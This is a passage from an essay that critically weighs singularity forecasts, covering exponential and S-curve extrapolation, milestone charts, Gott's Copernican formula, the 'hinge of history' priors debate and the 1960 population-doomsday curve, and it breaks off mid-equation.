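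James McWilliams wrote in The Texas Observer that every generation thinks its own moment special, and that most of these "collective Cassandras" had outlived their own predictions. This is a reason to doubt the timetable, because a feeling every generation has is no evidence that any of them is right. But one generation may still have better grounds than the others, and Kurzweil thought his charts provided them. McWilliams's point is much stronger if a chart like Kurzweil's, drawn in any century, would have shown a spike at the end.

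### An exponential curve has no knee

Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years. Over any fifty years it grows 32-fold. The curve for 2000 to 2100 is therefore the curve for 1950 to 2050 with every value multiplied by 32, and after relabelling the vertical axis nobody could tell the two charts apart. In general,

e^(*r*(*t* + *s*)) = e^(*rs*) × e^(*rt*)

so moving a distance *s* along an exponential only rescales the vertical axis. No part of the curve has a bend that the other parts lack.

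Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, used this fact against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He moved the apparent knee of a single exponential from about time 70 to about time 7 by enlarging the vertical scale.

*The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, includes charts by Philip Winston in which the steep part of the curve moves ahead each time he extends it. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a "traveling mirage". He overstated the mathematics when he wrote that the slope is infinite wherever the chart ends, since an exponential has a finite slope everywhere. But he was right that readers cannot infer the date of the singularity from a steep right-hand edge.

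This invalidates any forecast based on how the chart looks, including Kurzweil's 2005 statement that technology was beginning to reach the knee of the curve. It also removes much of the support for McKibben's spike, because he borrowed the idea of the knee from the futurists.

This criticism does not rule out forecasts based on a threshold. Modis allowed that "knee" could mean an absolute level that most observers would call high. A computer that gets steadily faster will, in some particular year, become fast enough to translate speech as people talk, which makes it much more useful without any jump in speed. Moravec's forecast was of this kind, since he asked when cheap computers would match the brain. Such a forecast is only as good as its estimate of the threshold, which has to come from outside the curve.

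The objection also does not apply to curves that rise faster than an exponential, such as Kurzweil's double exponential of 2001, because a later stretch of such a curve is not a rescaled copy of an earlier one. But the trend he described in 2024 was an ordinary exponential, so the objection applies fully to it.

### An S-curve looks exponential at first

If an exponential and an S-curve both start at 1 with almost the same growth rate, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, then the S-curve is at 1,000*E*/(999 + *E*) when the exponential reaches *E*.

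| Exponential | S-curve | S-curve as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9% |

At 100 the exponential has doubled more than six times, yet the curves differ by only 9 per cent, which errors in the data could easily hide. A forecaster who extends the exponential from there will be wrong by a factor of two when it has risen another tenfold, and by a factor of eleven when it has risen tenfold again.

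Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that all natural growth follows S-curves. The rate of growth depends on how much growth has already happened and how much remains, so it is greatest in the middle. According to Modis, Kurzweil replied that the ceilings are so distant that growth will not level off until after the singularity, and that growth continues through a succession of paradigms, each with its own S-curve. Modis answered that a series of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also levels off.

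Kurzweil's second reply answers those who expect computing to stall because one method has run out, as vacuum tubes did. Modis may be right about the larger curve, but we still wouldn't know how high it goes. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, the forecasts for the next few decades barely change.

In 2006 Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from three kinds of growth that people had described as explosive: world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. He judged that the knee of each curve came between 3 and 28 per cent of its ceiling, and inferred that any trend at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. In 2012 he compared a process early in its growth to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He argued that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth, and lowered his estimate of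 the growth left to about fourteenfold.

This estimate depends on the same knee that Modis had said nobody could define rigorously. There is also no good reason why a technology's effect on society should depend on how much growth it has left. Later figures for computing also count against Modis. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, the year he had announced the knee. Modis saw two S-curves behind such figures, one for processor performance and one for cost. Even if each had a hundredfold improvement left, the combined gain would be at most 10,000-fold, less than Kurzweil's figure.

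Modis's difficulty is a general one. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that early data reveal a curve's growth rate but very little about its ceiling, because the force that will slow the growth is still too weak to measure. In one example, a quantity grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

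They also fitted S-curves to a simulated epidemic while it was spreading. Until the epidemic passed its real midpoint, the fitted curves kept putting the midpoint near the date of the forecast. Predictions of "peak oil" have gone wrong in the same way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose.

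People who fit S-curves therefore also tend to find a turning point in the present. In 2002 Modis forecast that the rate of change was about to stop accelerating. In 2012 he wrote that the baby boomers would see more change in their lives than anyone before or after them, the kind of claim that annoyed McWilliams. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he again found that the rate of change is at its maximum now.

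The S-curve comparison rules out growth without limit and makes any long extrapolation much less certain. Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress by 2100 needs ten doublings in a row, and the first few would not show whether the rest would follow. His forecast of a machine with the computing power of one brain needs far less growth, and growth might not level off until well after that point.

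The historian Michael Bess thought Kurzweil's numbers were self-refuting. Kurzweil had written that the world would match the twentieth century's progress in fourteen years, and then again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess kept halving the interval. By the fifteenth step, less than thirty years on, a century's progress would take about eight hours.

But Kurzweil's stated assumption was that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in about 12.5 years, then in 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. These intervals shrink more slowly than Bess supposed, though by 2100 they would still be down to a week. That sounds absurd, but so might today's pace have seemed to a farmer in 1700.

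Bess's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is a better argument. The reaction doubles repeatedly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Real exponential growth always ends, but by then the bomb has exploded. A process can therefore follow an S-curve and still change everything around it before it levels off.

### The milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil also argued from the history of life and technology. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic. The events lie close to a straight line, so the gaps shrink roughly in proportion to their distance from the present.

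Such a pattern is hyperbolic, so the gaps shrink to nothing at a finite date. After a reader complained that an exponential never reaches infinity, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments below his post *The Singularity Is Far* that one might expect a literal singularity if explosions of growth themselves come faster and faster. The objection about the knee therefore does not refute this chart, and critics have had to question the list of events.

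Modis compiled much of the list himself. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how he combined thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them clusters of events. He treated the milestones as equally important and measured the complexity each one added by how soon the next one followed. His measure of complexity therefore depends entirely on which events are on the list.

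Kurzweil's defence against the charge of choosing convenient events was that many lists showed the same trend. By Modis's account, he claimed fifteen independent sources. Modis replied that he had collected fourteen of the lists himself and that they were not all independent:

- The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied his milestones without dates, and Modis added the dates.
- Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, which the other lists had heavily influenced.
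- One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.
- Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" came with dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the present. Most of the others covered one specialist's field.
- Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others.

Boyer's list also included future milestones. He expected the next to be the devastation of other species and the environment by human activity, and the one after that to be the disappearance of humans.

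Even fifteen truly independent lists could share a bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time and knew recent events in more detail. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this doubt about his own sequence of events in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He noted that two centuries separated the first mechanical calculator from Charles Babbage's designs for a programmable computer. The founding of computer science followed a century later, and the World Wide Web fifty years after that. He continued the series and got a convergence point between 2030 and 2040, then asked whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

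Memory could produce such a pattern even if important events had always happened at a steady rate. A chronicler might list three events from the last ten years, three from the ninety years before that and three from the nine hundred before that. The average gaps would be about 3, 30 and 300 years, and the chart would show a smooth acceleration towards the chronicler's own time.

Kelly claimed that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same graph in 1800, would have found a singularity in 1800. That is plausible if Franklin had chosen his own events. If he had used Kurzweil's list and stopped at 1800, the line should have flattened out towards the end, because the gaps were then shrinking towards a date two centuries later. Old lists would therefore be a good test, and would confirm the bias towards recent events if they also crowd towards their compilers' lifetimes.

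Bias in choosing the milestones cannot explain the whole trend, since no choice of events would put farming or writing a billion years ago. The bias matters most in the last few centuries, because the predicted date depends on the milestones from that period, and they are the most open to choice. An event a million years ago would appear at almost the same place on the chart whether the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing in 2045 or in 2300.

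A simple extrapolation from past milestones has already failed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update twenty years after his first article, Modis reported that an exponential trend had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. The first of these was due 13.4 years after 1995, and each later gap was half as long as the one before, so the series would have ended in late 2021.

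Modis saw no milestone in any of the three years, though another judge might have counted something. His S-curve predicted the next one around 2033, but by 2025 he was already counting AI as a milestone, which suggests that his own forecast was too late. The missing milestones weaken Kurzweil's claim to have found a law of history, but they don't affect his date of 2045, which he took from the trend in computing.

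### Inventions that changed daily life

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, doubted that progress had accelerated at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and new means of controlling reproduction.

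The comparison is a useful corrective to charts of computing power because it focuses on what the machines did for people. But it depends on what is listed, as much as Kurzweil's chart does. One reader, who said he had begun by agreeing with Nordmann, replied with a long list of changes since 1957, including medical scanners, container shipping, satellites and online shopping. Another pointed out that the magazine's illustration showed a large light bulb and a small personal computer.

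Nordmann's objection to borrowed trends is stronger. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain implant or similar device, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts inferred that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that faster electronics would not change this. Others expected chips that test a drop of blood to transform medicine at the pace of Moore's law. He wrote that doctors already had more measurements than they could use but lacked an understanding of disease. He called this kind of reasoning extrapolating an extrapolation.

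The argument undermines Kurzweil's 2001 plan to copy the brain, which assumed that understanding would advance as fast as scanning, and supports Talbott's doubts about designer babies. It does not apply to forecasts about computing itself.

### Fast computers and bad software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted Moore's law but denied that it would make computers intelligent. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that software hardly improved as machines got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same.

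Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work needed to solve it. The parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the slow ones limit the rest; his hard disk, for example, had grown faster than the connection to it. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to remove. Software is also brittle, he wrote. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop the whole system.

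He also had another argument against self-improving machines. Living things and computer systems both have layers that change at different speeds, and in every example he knew, a layer that changes quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought a program running on top of an old operating system would face similar limits. Human culture looks like a counterexample, since it changes much faster than genes and has changed enormously.

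Lanier's essay is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a fast enough computer must be a mind. It is weaker as a prediction about software, because he was mostly judging programs that people write by hand. He admitted that his complaint was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Programs could learn both tasks from examples, which is also how the language models that Kurzweil relied on in 2024 get their abilities. Brittle code is much less of an obstacle if engineers do not have to write those abilities themselves.

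Lanier did not deny that a turning point was near either. He expected "huge and sudden changes in the near future", and feared that the rich might buy something close to immortality and become almost a separate species. He objected that the futurists described technology as acting on its own, when particular people would be responsible for whatever happened.

### Does a hard problem take a long time?

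Aaronson conceded more to Kurzweil than most critics did. He agreed that ending disease and death would be good, thought that uploading minds was compatible with physics, and noted that Kurzweil knew every apparent exponential was really an S-curve or something similar. But he disagreed with Kurzweil's assumption that present trends would continue until they met the limits of physics. He thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed, and that war or environmental damage could undo a great deal of progress.

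His main argument came from his own field. Theoretical computer scientists can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that somebody must answer first. He thought there were many such questions to answer before human-level AI. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely researchers are to discover that it was the wrong goal. If forced to guess, he said, he would put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

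Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. Not knowing how to build a thinking machine does not show that building one will take a long time. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. He added that Moore's law did not help predict AI either.

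Yudkowsky's reply shows that the guess of centuries is unfounded, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's date of 2045 either. If the timing depends on discoveries not yet made, a forecaster should spread the probability widely over the next few decades and the next few centuries. Kurzweil is too confident in naming an exact year, and so is anyone who confidently rules out a singularity in our lifetimes.

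## Is it unlikely that we live at a turning point in history?

James McWilliams complains that every generation thinks its own moment special. There is also a statistical reason for doubt, since if history is long and turning points are rare, any one generation probably does not live at one. This does not settle the matter, because some generations do live at turning points. But a statistician can estimate the odds and work out how strong the other evidence would have to be to outweigh them.

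### Gott's formula

The Copernican principle is named after Copernicus, who denied that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. The American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied it to time in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), a short paper in *Nature*. He later explained to general readers that an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary place than a special one because there are many more ordinary places, and he thought the same was true of moments.

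Suppose that something lasts for a total time *T*, and that we come across it at a random moment, when it has already lasted for a time *p*. The fraction *p*/*T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At 39/40, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. At 1/40, it is 39 times as long. If *f* is the length of the future, then with 95 per cent confidence

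*p*/39 < *f* < 39*p*

More generally, the chance that the future lasts more than *Y* times as long as the past is 1/(1 + *Y*).

Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old, which gives the species between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. The formula uses no biology, but he pointed out that most species last between 1 and 11 million years, and mammal species about 2 million on average.

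He also tested it on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. Some years later, Gott reported a success rate of 94.55 per cent with one case still open, or 17 failures in 312. The formula was therefore right on average over a large mixed group, but it can still be badly wrong about a member whom we know more about. For a president who took office yesterday, it gives a 97.5 per cent chance of leaving within 39 days, even if the constitution sets a term of four years.

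The physicist Carlton Caves made a wider criticism in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He found "a grain of truth" in Gott's proposal but denied that it had the universal predictive power Gott claimed. Gott derives his rule by taking a lifetime as fixed and working out where in it an observer is likely to be. He then applies the rule in reverse, starting from a known age to work out the likely lifetime. This reversal is the weak step because it requires an assumption about which lifetimes were likely before we knew the age.

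Gott's answer follows if the prior probability of a lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*, which makes a lifetime between 1 and 10 million years as likely as one between 10 and 100 million. If the prior is proportional to 1/*T*² instead, long lifetimes are less likely, and the range for our species becomes about 2,500 to 1.1 million years. The Copernican principle does not determine which prior to use.

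The result also depends on whether we count people or years. At least 100 billion people have lived so far. If each of us is a random person rather than an observer in a random year, the formula predicts between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion more births. At roughly 130 million births a year, we would reach the lower limit in only about 20 years, compared with 5,100 years when we count by time.

Even if Gott's range for how long the species will last is right, we could still be living at a turning point. Someone applying his formula 10,000 years ago, when farming was beginning and the species was about 190,000 years old, would have predicted that it would last between 4,900 and 7.4 million more years. That prediction has held so far, yet farming changed almost everything about how people lived. A forecast of survival conflicts only with a turning point that ends the species, as Moravec's might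 if robots replaced humanity.

### The hinge of history

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, thought our time was special because of what people could do in it. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quoted these statements and noted that Parfit gave no argument for them in his books. In a 2015 talk, however, he argued that human beings may be the only intelligent life in the observable universe, and that while they all live on one planet, a single disaster such as an asteroid could end them. The danger will be smaller, he said, once they have spread to other planets.

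William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, described two broader views that would make this a hinge of history. On the *time of perils* view, which he traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have gained the power to destroy themselves before gaining the wisdom to avoid it, but the risk will fall if they survive the next few centuries. On the *value lock-in* view, which he associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, some technology, most likely AI more intelligent than people, will soon let those who control it impose their values on the whole of the future.

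MacAskill wanted a definition that would help people decide whether to spend money on good causes now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the present must offer very unusual opportunities to justify spending now. He therefore defined the influence of a time as the expected good that someone could do then by spending a unit of resources directly. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as events. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future without knowing it lived at what he called a pivotal time, but not an influential one.

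His main argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history uses the *self-sampling assumption*, under which each of us should reason as if we were a random choice from all the people who will ever live. If 5.4 million people live in Scotland, the chance that a given resident is among its 100 funniest is 1 in 54,000, before we have any evidence of how funny that person is. By the same rule, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. The chance is far lower if people settle a small part of the galaxy.

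MacAskill had based his prior on the number of centuries in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. That chance alone gives an expected million centuries, and so a prior of 1 in a million that any given century is the most influential. If the most influential century could only fall in the first tenth, the prior for each century in that tenth is 1 in 100,000.

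MacAskill also drew on the past. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last, so MacAskill thought that person would have done better to pass resources on to us. He reasoned that our descendants will likewise know more than we do and so should be more influential.

In his reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen attacked both arguments. He pointed out that MacAskill had built a huge future population into the claim he was testing. Parfit called the present decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. If we allow for that possibility, we have to average the odds across possible futures, not the number of people.

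Suppose this century is equally likely to be the last century or the first of a million. If it is the last, the probability that it is the most influential of those remaining is 1, and if it is the first of a million, the probability is 1 in a million. The average of the two is slightly over one half. Using the average number of centuries, about 500,000, would wrongly give a probability of 1 in 500,000. In Mogensen's own example, a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's lowest prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

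The correction strengthens the case of those who fear an early end but does little to support Kurzweil's. He expected an enormous future, and MacAskill's low odds still apply to any scenario in which that future arrives.

On the argument from the past, Mogensen objected that MacAskill never clearly distinguished spending from investing. MacAskill counted time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but treated shaping the values of an age, such as through a religion, as possibly direct influence. Mogensen also pointed out that the expected good from investing may have risen along with that from spending. In that case, a long rise in influence gives no reason to wait.

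In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?* (2025), Roussos, Adler and colleagues compared six definitions from the literature and proposed a new one based on decision theory. They asked whether each definition centred on human agency, helped people decide what to do and had consequences for how resources are used. None fully met all three tests. They concluded that dangers such as human extinction can justify urgent action whether or not the present is the most critical time.

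### Priors that favour early times

In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, objected that its conclusion depended mostly on its prior. He thought the chance of a hinge should decline over time, because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or somebody locks in their values in one century, no later century can be the hinge.

Ord illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the unknown chance of such an event in any given century. After *n* centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance is roughly 1 in 2,000. If we count by people instead, it rises to about 1 in 20, because about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Ord preferred a slightly different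 prior that halves both figures, but even the 2.5 per cent this gives when counting by people is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's figure.

Ord noted that Gott's reasoning leads to the same kind of prior. If a turning point would end a period that has lasted *p* years, Gott's formula gives a chance of 100/(*p* + 100) that the period ends within the next century.

| Start of the period | Length so far | Chance that it ends within a century |
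|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 0.05% |
| Beginning of farming | 10,000 years | 1% |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 years | 29% |

The choice of starting date changes the answer almost 600-fold, which was one of MacAskill's objections to Ord's method. He also objected that the probabilities do not sum to one. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but Laplace's rule gives the three a combined probability of only three quarters.

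Ord replied that he would not use the rule for every superlative. It suits an event that cannot happen again once it has happened, but not the arrival of the strongest person ever, who could live at any time. He also objected that MacAskill's method would make human extinction in the next century seem almost impossible before anyone had looked at the dangers.

Another commenter made a related distinction between firsts and mosts. The first year in which somebody is called Steve probably comes early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could come much later. Building the first machine that can improve itself would be a first, so Ord's prior fits it better. MacAskill's prior fits better when the question is which century is the most influential, unless a one-off event makes that century influential.

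History provides a rough test of the two priors. One participant pointed out that MacAskill's principle would have made it extremely unlikely that humanity's first million years would include both farming and a journey to the Moon. Someone else replied that priors like Ord's would have made it surprising that both took so long. The historical record is therefore evidence against a very low uniform prior, but it doesn't confirm the alternative.

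### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill thought that the best argument that we live at the hinge of history was the unusual speed of economic growth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in detail in *This Can't Go On*. He supposed that the world economy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

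Karnofsky concluded that growth must eventually slow, collapse, or speed up and hit its limits sooner. There can be at most about 82 more centuries of growth at today's pace, and an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years. Unless long declines make room for more growth, ours is therefore one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

Some readers objected that people can become better off without using more matter, for instance through better music or medicine. Karnofsky answered them at length in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted in the original essay that future technology might support a whole civilisation's worth of value per atom, but he thought this would require a far deeper change in human life than any so far. Anyone who rejects his limit for this reason is therefore predicting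 a turning point at some time.

Others asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky explained that he tries to imagine himself as an observer billions of years old, to whom the present growth rate has only just begun. This is a reasonable way to choose a prior, and it reduces the candidates for the century of fastest growth from millions to about eighty. It is a poor way to choose a date, though, because it does not favour the twenty-first century over the twenty-fifth.

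MacAskill made the same point about influence. He thought that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, we should assign at least a 10 per cent probability to living in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, this gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential. He added that rapid change may even reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future, because it ruins long-term plans.

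### Fastest change, greatest influence, last chance

Several disagreements about whether the present is special arise because "special" can mean three things: that change is fastest now, that people now have the greatest influence over what follows, or that this is the last chance to choose. Any of these can be true without the others. The founders of the United States, for example, had great influence over later institutions when economic growth was slow by modern standards, and John Adams thought the institutions they were making would last for thousands of years.

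Kurzweil's claim requires the coming decades to bring more change than any earlier ones. This is not improbable in itself, because if change keeps accelerating, each generation sees the fastest change so far. The odds are against the claim that change will never be faster again. Kurzweil's critic Modis made that claim by placing the present at the inflection point of an S-curve, whereas Kurzweil expected acceleration to continue long after 2045. But the odds are strongly against Kurzweil's prediction of a singular event in one particular year.

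Parfit's claim is about *greatest influence*, and Kurzweil's argument does not depend on it. Kurzweil told More that halting the process is essentially impossible. If so, the century may be astonishing and still leave individuals with little power over the outcome.

McKibben's argument relies on the idea of a *last chance to choose*. In its modest form, his claim was that people could refuse germline engineering more easily before anyone had used it than afterwards. The same can be true of many technologies in many decades. McKibben's three thresholds, from nuclear weapons to germline engineering, all fell within a single lifetime. A low prior probability of living at a unique moment hardly weakens his claim, which depends on how close the technology is and how hard it would be to reverse.

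The stronger form of the claim was that engineered children would lose the freedom to choose differently. C. S. Lewis had described such a future in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage that MacAskill's post reprints. Lewis, who set his example in the hundredth century, argued that if the people of one age gained the power, through eugenics and education, to make their descendants whatever they pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. There could be only one such "dominant age", so anyone who says that it is ours faces the long odds that MacAskill described.

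Holt and McWilliams need only show that the evidence available in 2003 was too weak to support any of these claims about the next few decades.

### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that we live at a turning point, given the evidence, are the odds before looking at the evidence multiplied by the *Bayes factor*. This factor is how many times more likely the evidence is at a turning point than in an ordinary century.

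If we count only changes as deep as farming and the Industrial Revolution, two have begun in about 2,000 centuries, which gives a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that any given century is a turning point. Suppose we have evidence that would certainly appear at a turning point but would also appear in one ordinary century out of a hundred. Among 1,000 centuries, we would expect to see it in the one turning point and in about 10 of the other 999. The chance that ours is the turning point is therefore about 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. If the evidence appears in only one ordinary century out of 10,000, the expected number of ordinary centuries with it falls to about 0.1, and the chance rises to 91 per cent.

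| Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 1% |

These rows cover roughly the range between Ord's prior and MacAskill's. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a Bayes factor of about 3. Statisticians conventionally call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about future technology could provide much stronger evidence than a good trial.

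McWilliams's remark concerns the other half of the calculation, how often ordinary times produce false alarms. If every generation has had equally good reason to think itself special, the Bayes factor is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the probability. In his post, MacAskill was more generous and supposed that only one century in the past 10,000 years would have given people strong-seeming evidence of a hinge, which makes the factor 100.

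He regarded this as conservative because his list of momentous times includes the lives of Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the world wars, which fall in at least seven centuries. Seven false alarms in a hundred centuries would reduce the factor to about 14, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise only to 1.4 per cent. But some of these alarms were not false, since a contemporary who called the Industrial Revolution a turning point would have been right by almost any definition. To test McWilliams's remark properly, a historian would have to collect such claims, including forgotten ones, from many periods and record how many came true.

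MacAskill also warned that a conclusion can be "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but we normally accept the order we see. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that their own century is the most important should suspect their reasoning. Events close to us are easier to see than distant ones, and people who campaign against a danger have a motive to believe that it is large. If such errors lead people in one ordinary century out of a hundred to the same conclusion, no argument of that kind can have a Bayes factor above 100.

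Several independent arguments can together exceed that limit, since two with factors of 100 multiply to 10,000. But the forecasts of 2003 were not independent. McKibben took his timetable largely from the futurists, and Kurzweil and Moravec relied on much the same history of computing, so the agreement among them provided little more evidence than a single forecast.

On a prior of 1 in 1,000, then, Holt could reasonably reject a confident forecast based on a few related charts. That would not have justified calling a turning point impossible or ignoring the risk, since a 9 per cent chance of a harmful and irreversible change is enough to warrant precautions. MacAskill himself thought a 0.1 per cent chance that we are living at the hinge of history might justify spending significant resources on the actions that would matter most if we were.

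The prior matters much less once people can observe the change instead of predicting it. In 1900, any given century was very unlikely to be the one in which people first exploded a nuclear weapon. By the end of August 1945, that low prior was no longer a reason for doubt, because the destruction of two cities would have been very hard to explain without an atomic bomb. Direct evidence that machines were designing better machines, each faster than the last, could have a similarly large Bayes factor, provided that observers could distinguish it from ordinary progress in computing.

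## Has progress accelerated over the long run?

The futurists' main evidence for a coming spike was that progress had accelerated in the past. Kurzweil's chart of milestones is a weak part of that evidence, because the result depends on which events people choose to include. Population counts and estimates of economic output leave less room for choice. Several researchers have used them to measure how growth has changed over thousands of years, and some of their curves reach infinity within a few decades of the present.

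### A population doomsday in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Its title announced "Doomsday" for Friday, 13 November 2026. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they had gathered 24 estimates of world population for the years 0 to 1958 and fitted a simple curve to them:

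*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. On 13 November 2026, 87 per cent of the way through the year, the divisor reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite population.

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to feed itself and grow faster. On their curve, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people alive. They evidently meant the date as a joke, but they seriously wanted governments to limit births.

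The table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1990 come from a list in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
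| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula's population estimate was about 8 per cent too low for 1960 and more than three times the actual figure for 2020. For 1 October 2026 it gives about 1.4 trillion people, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to an essay by the economist David Roodman for Open Philanthropy. Yet the population stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that this was still true in 1994. The population had started with a lead, and until about 1975 it grew faster than the formula required. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 per cent a year, but actual growth was less than 2 per cent, so the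 lead soon disappeared.

Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. They had about 2.5 children each on average in the late 2010s, compared with 5 in the early 1950s. The formula assumed that as humanity became more capable, it would always use its abilities to support more people, but after the 1960s it increasingly used them to raise incomes instead.

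### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Michael Kremer, then an economist at MIT, offered an economic explanation for the curve in 1993. His model combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever people can produce more food, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level, so only better technology allows a larger population. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Everyone can use a new idea, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.

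Let *A* be the level of technology, *p* the population and *g* the inventiveness of each person. Technology then grows at the rate *gp*. Output depends on technology, land and labour, and if α is the exponent on labour, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The growth rate of population is therefore

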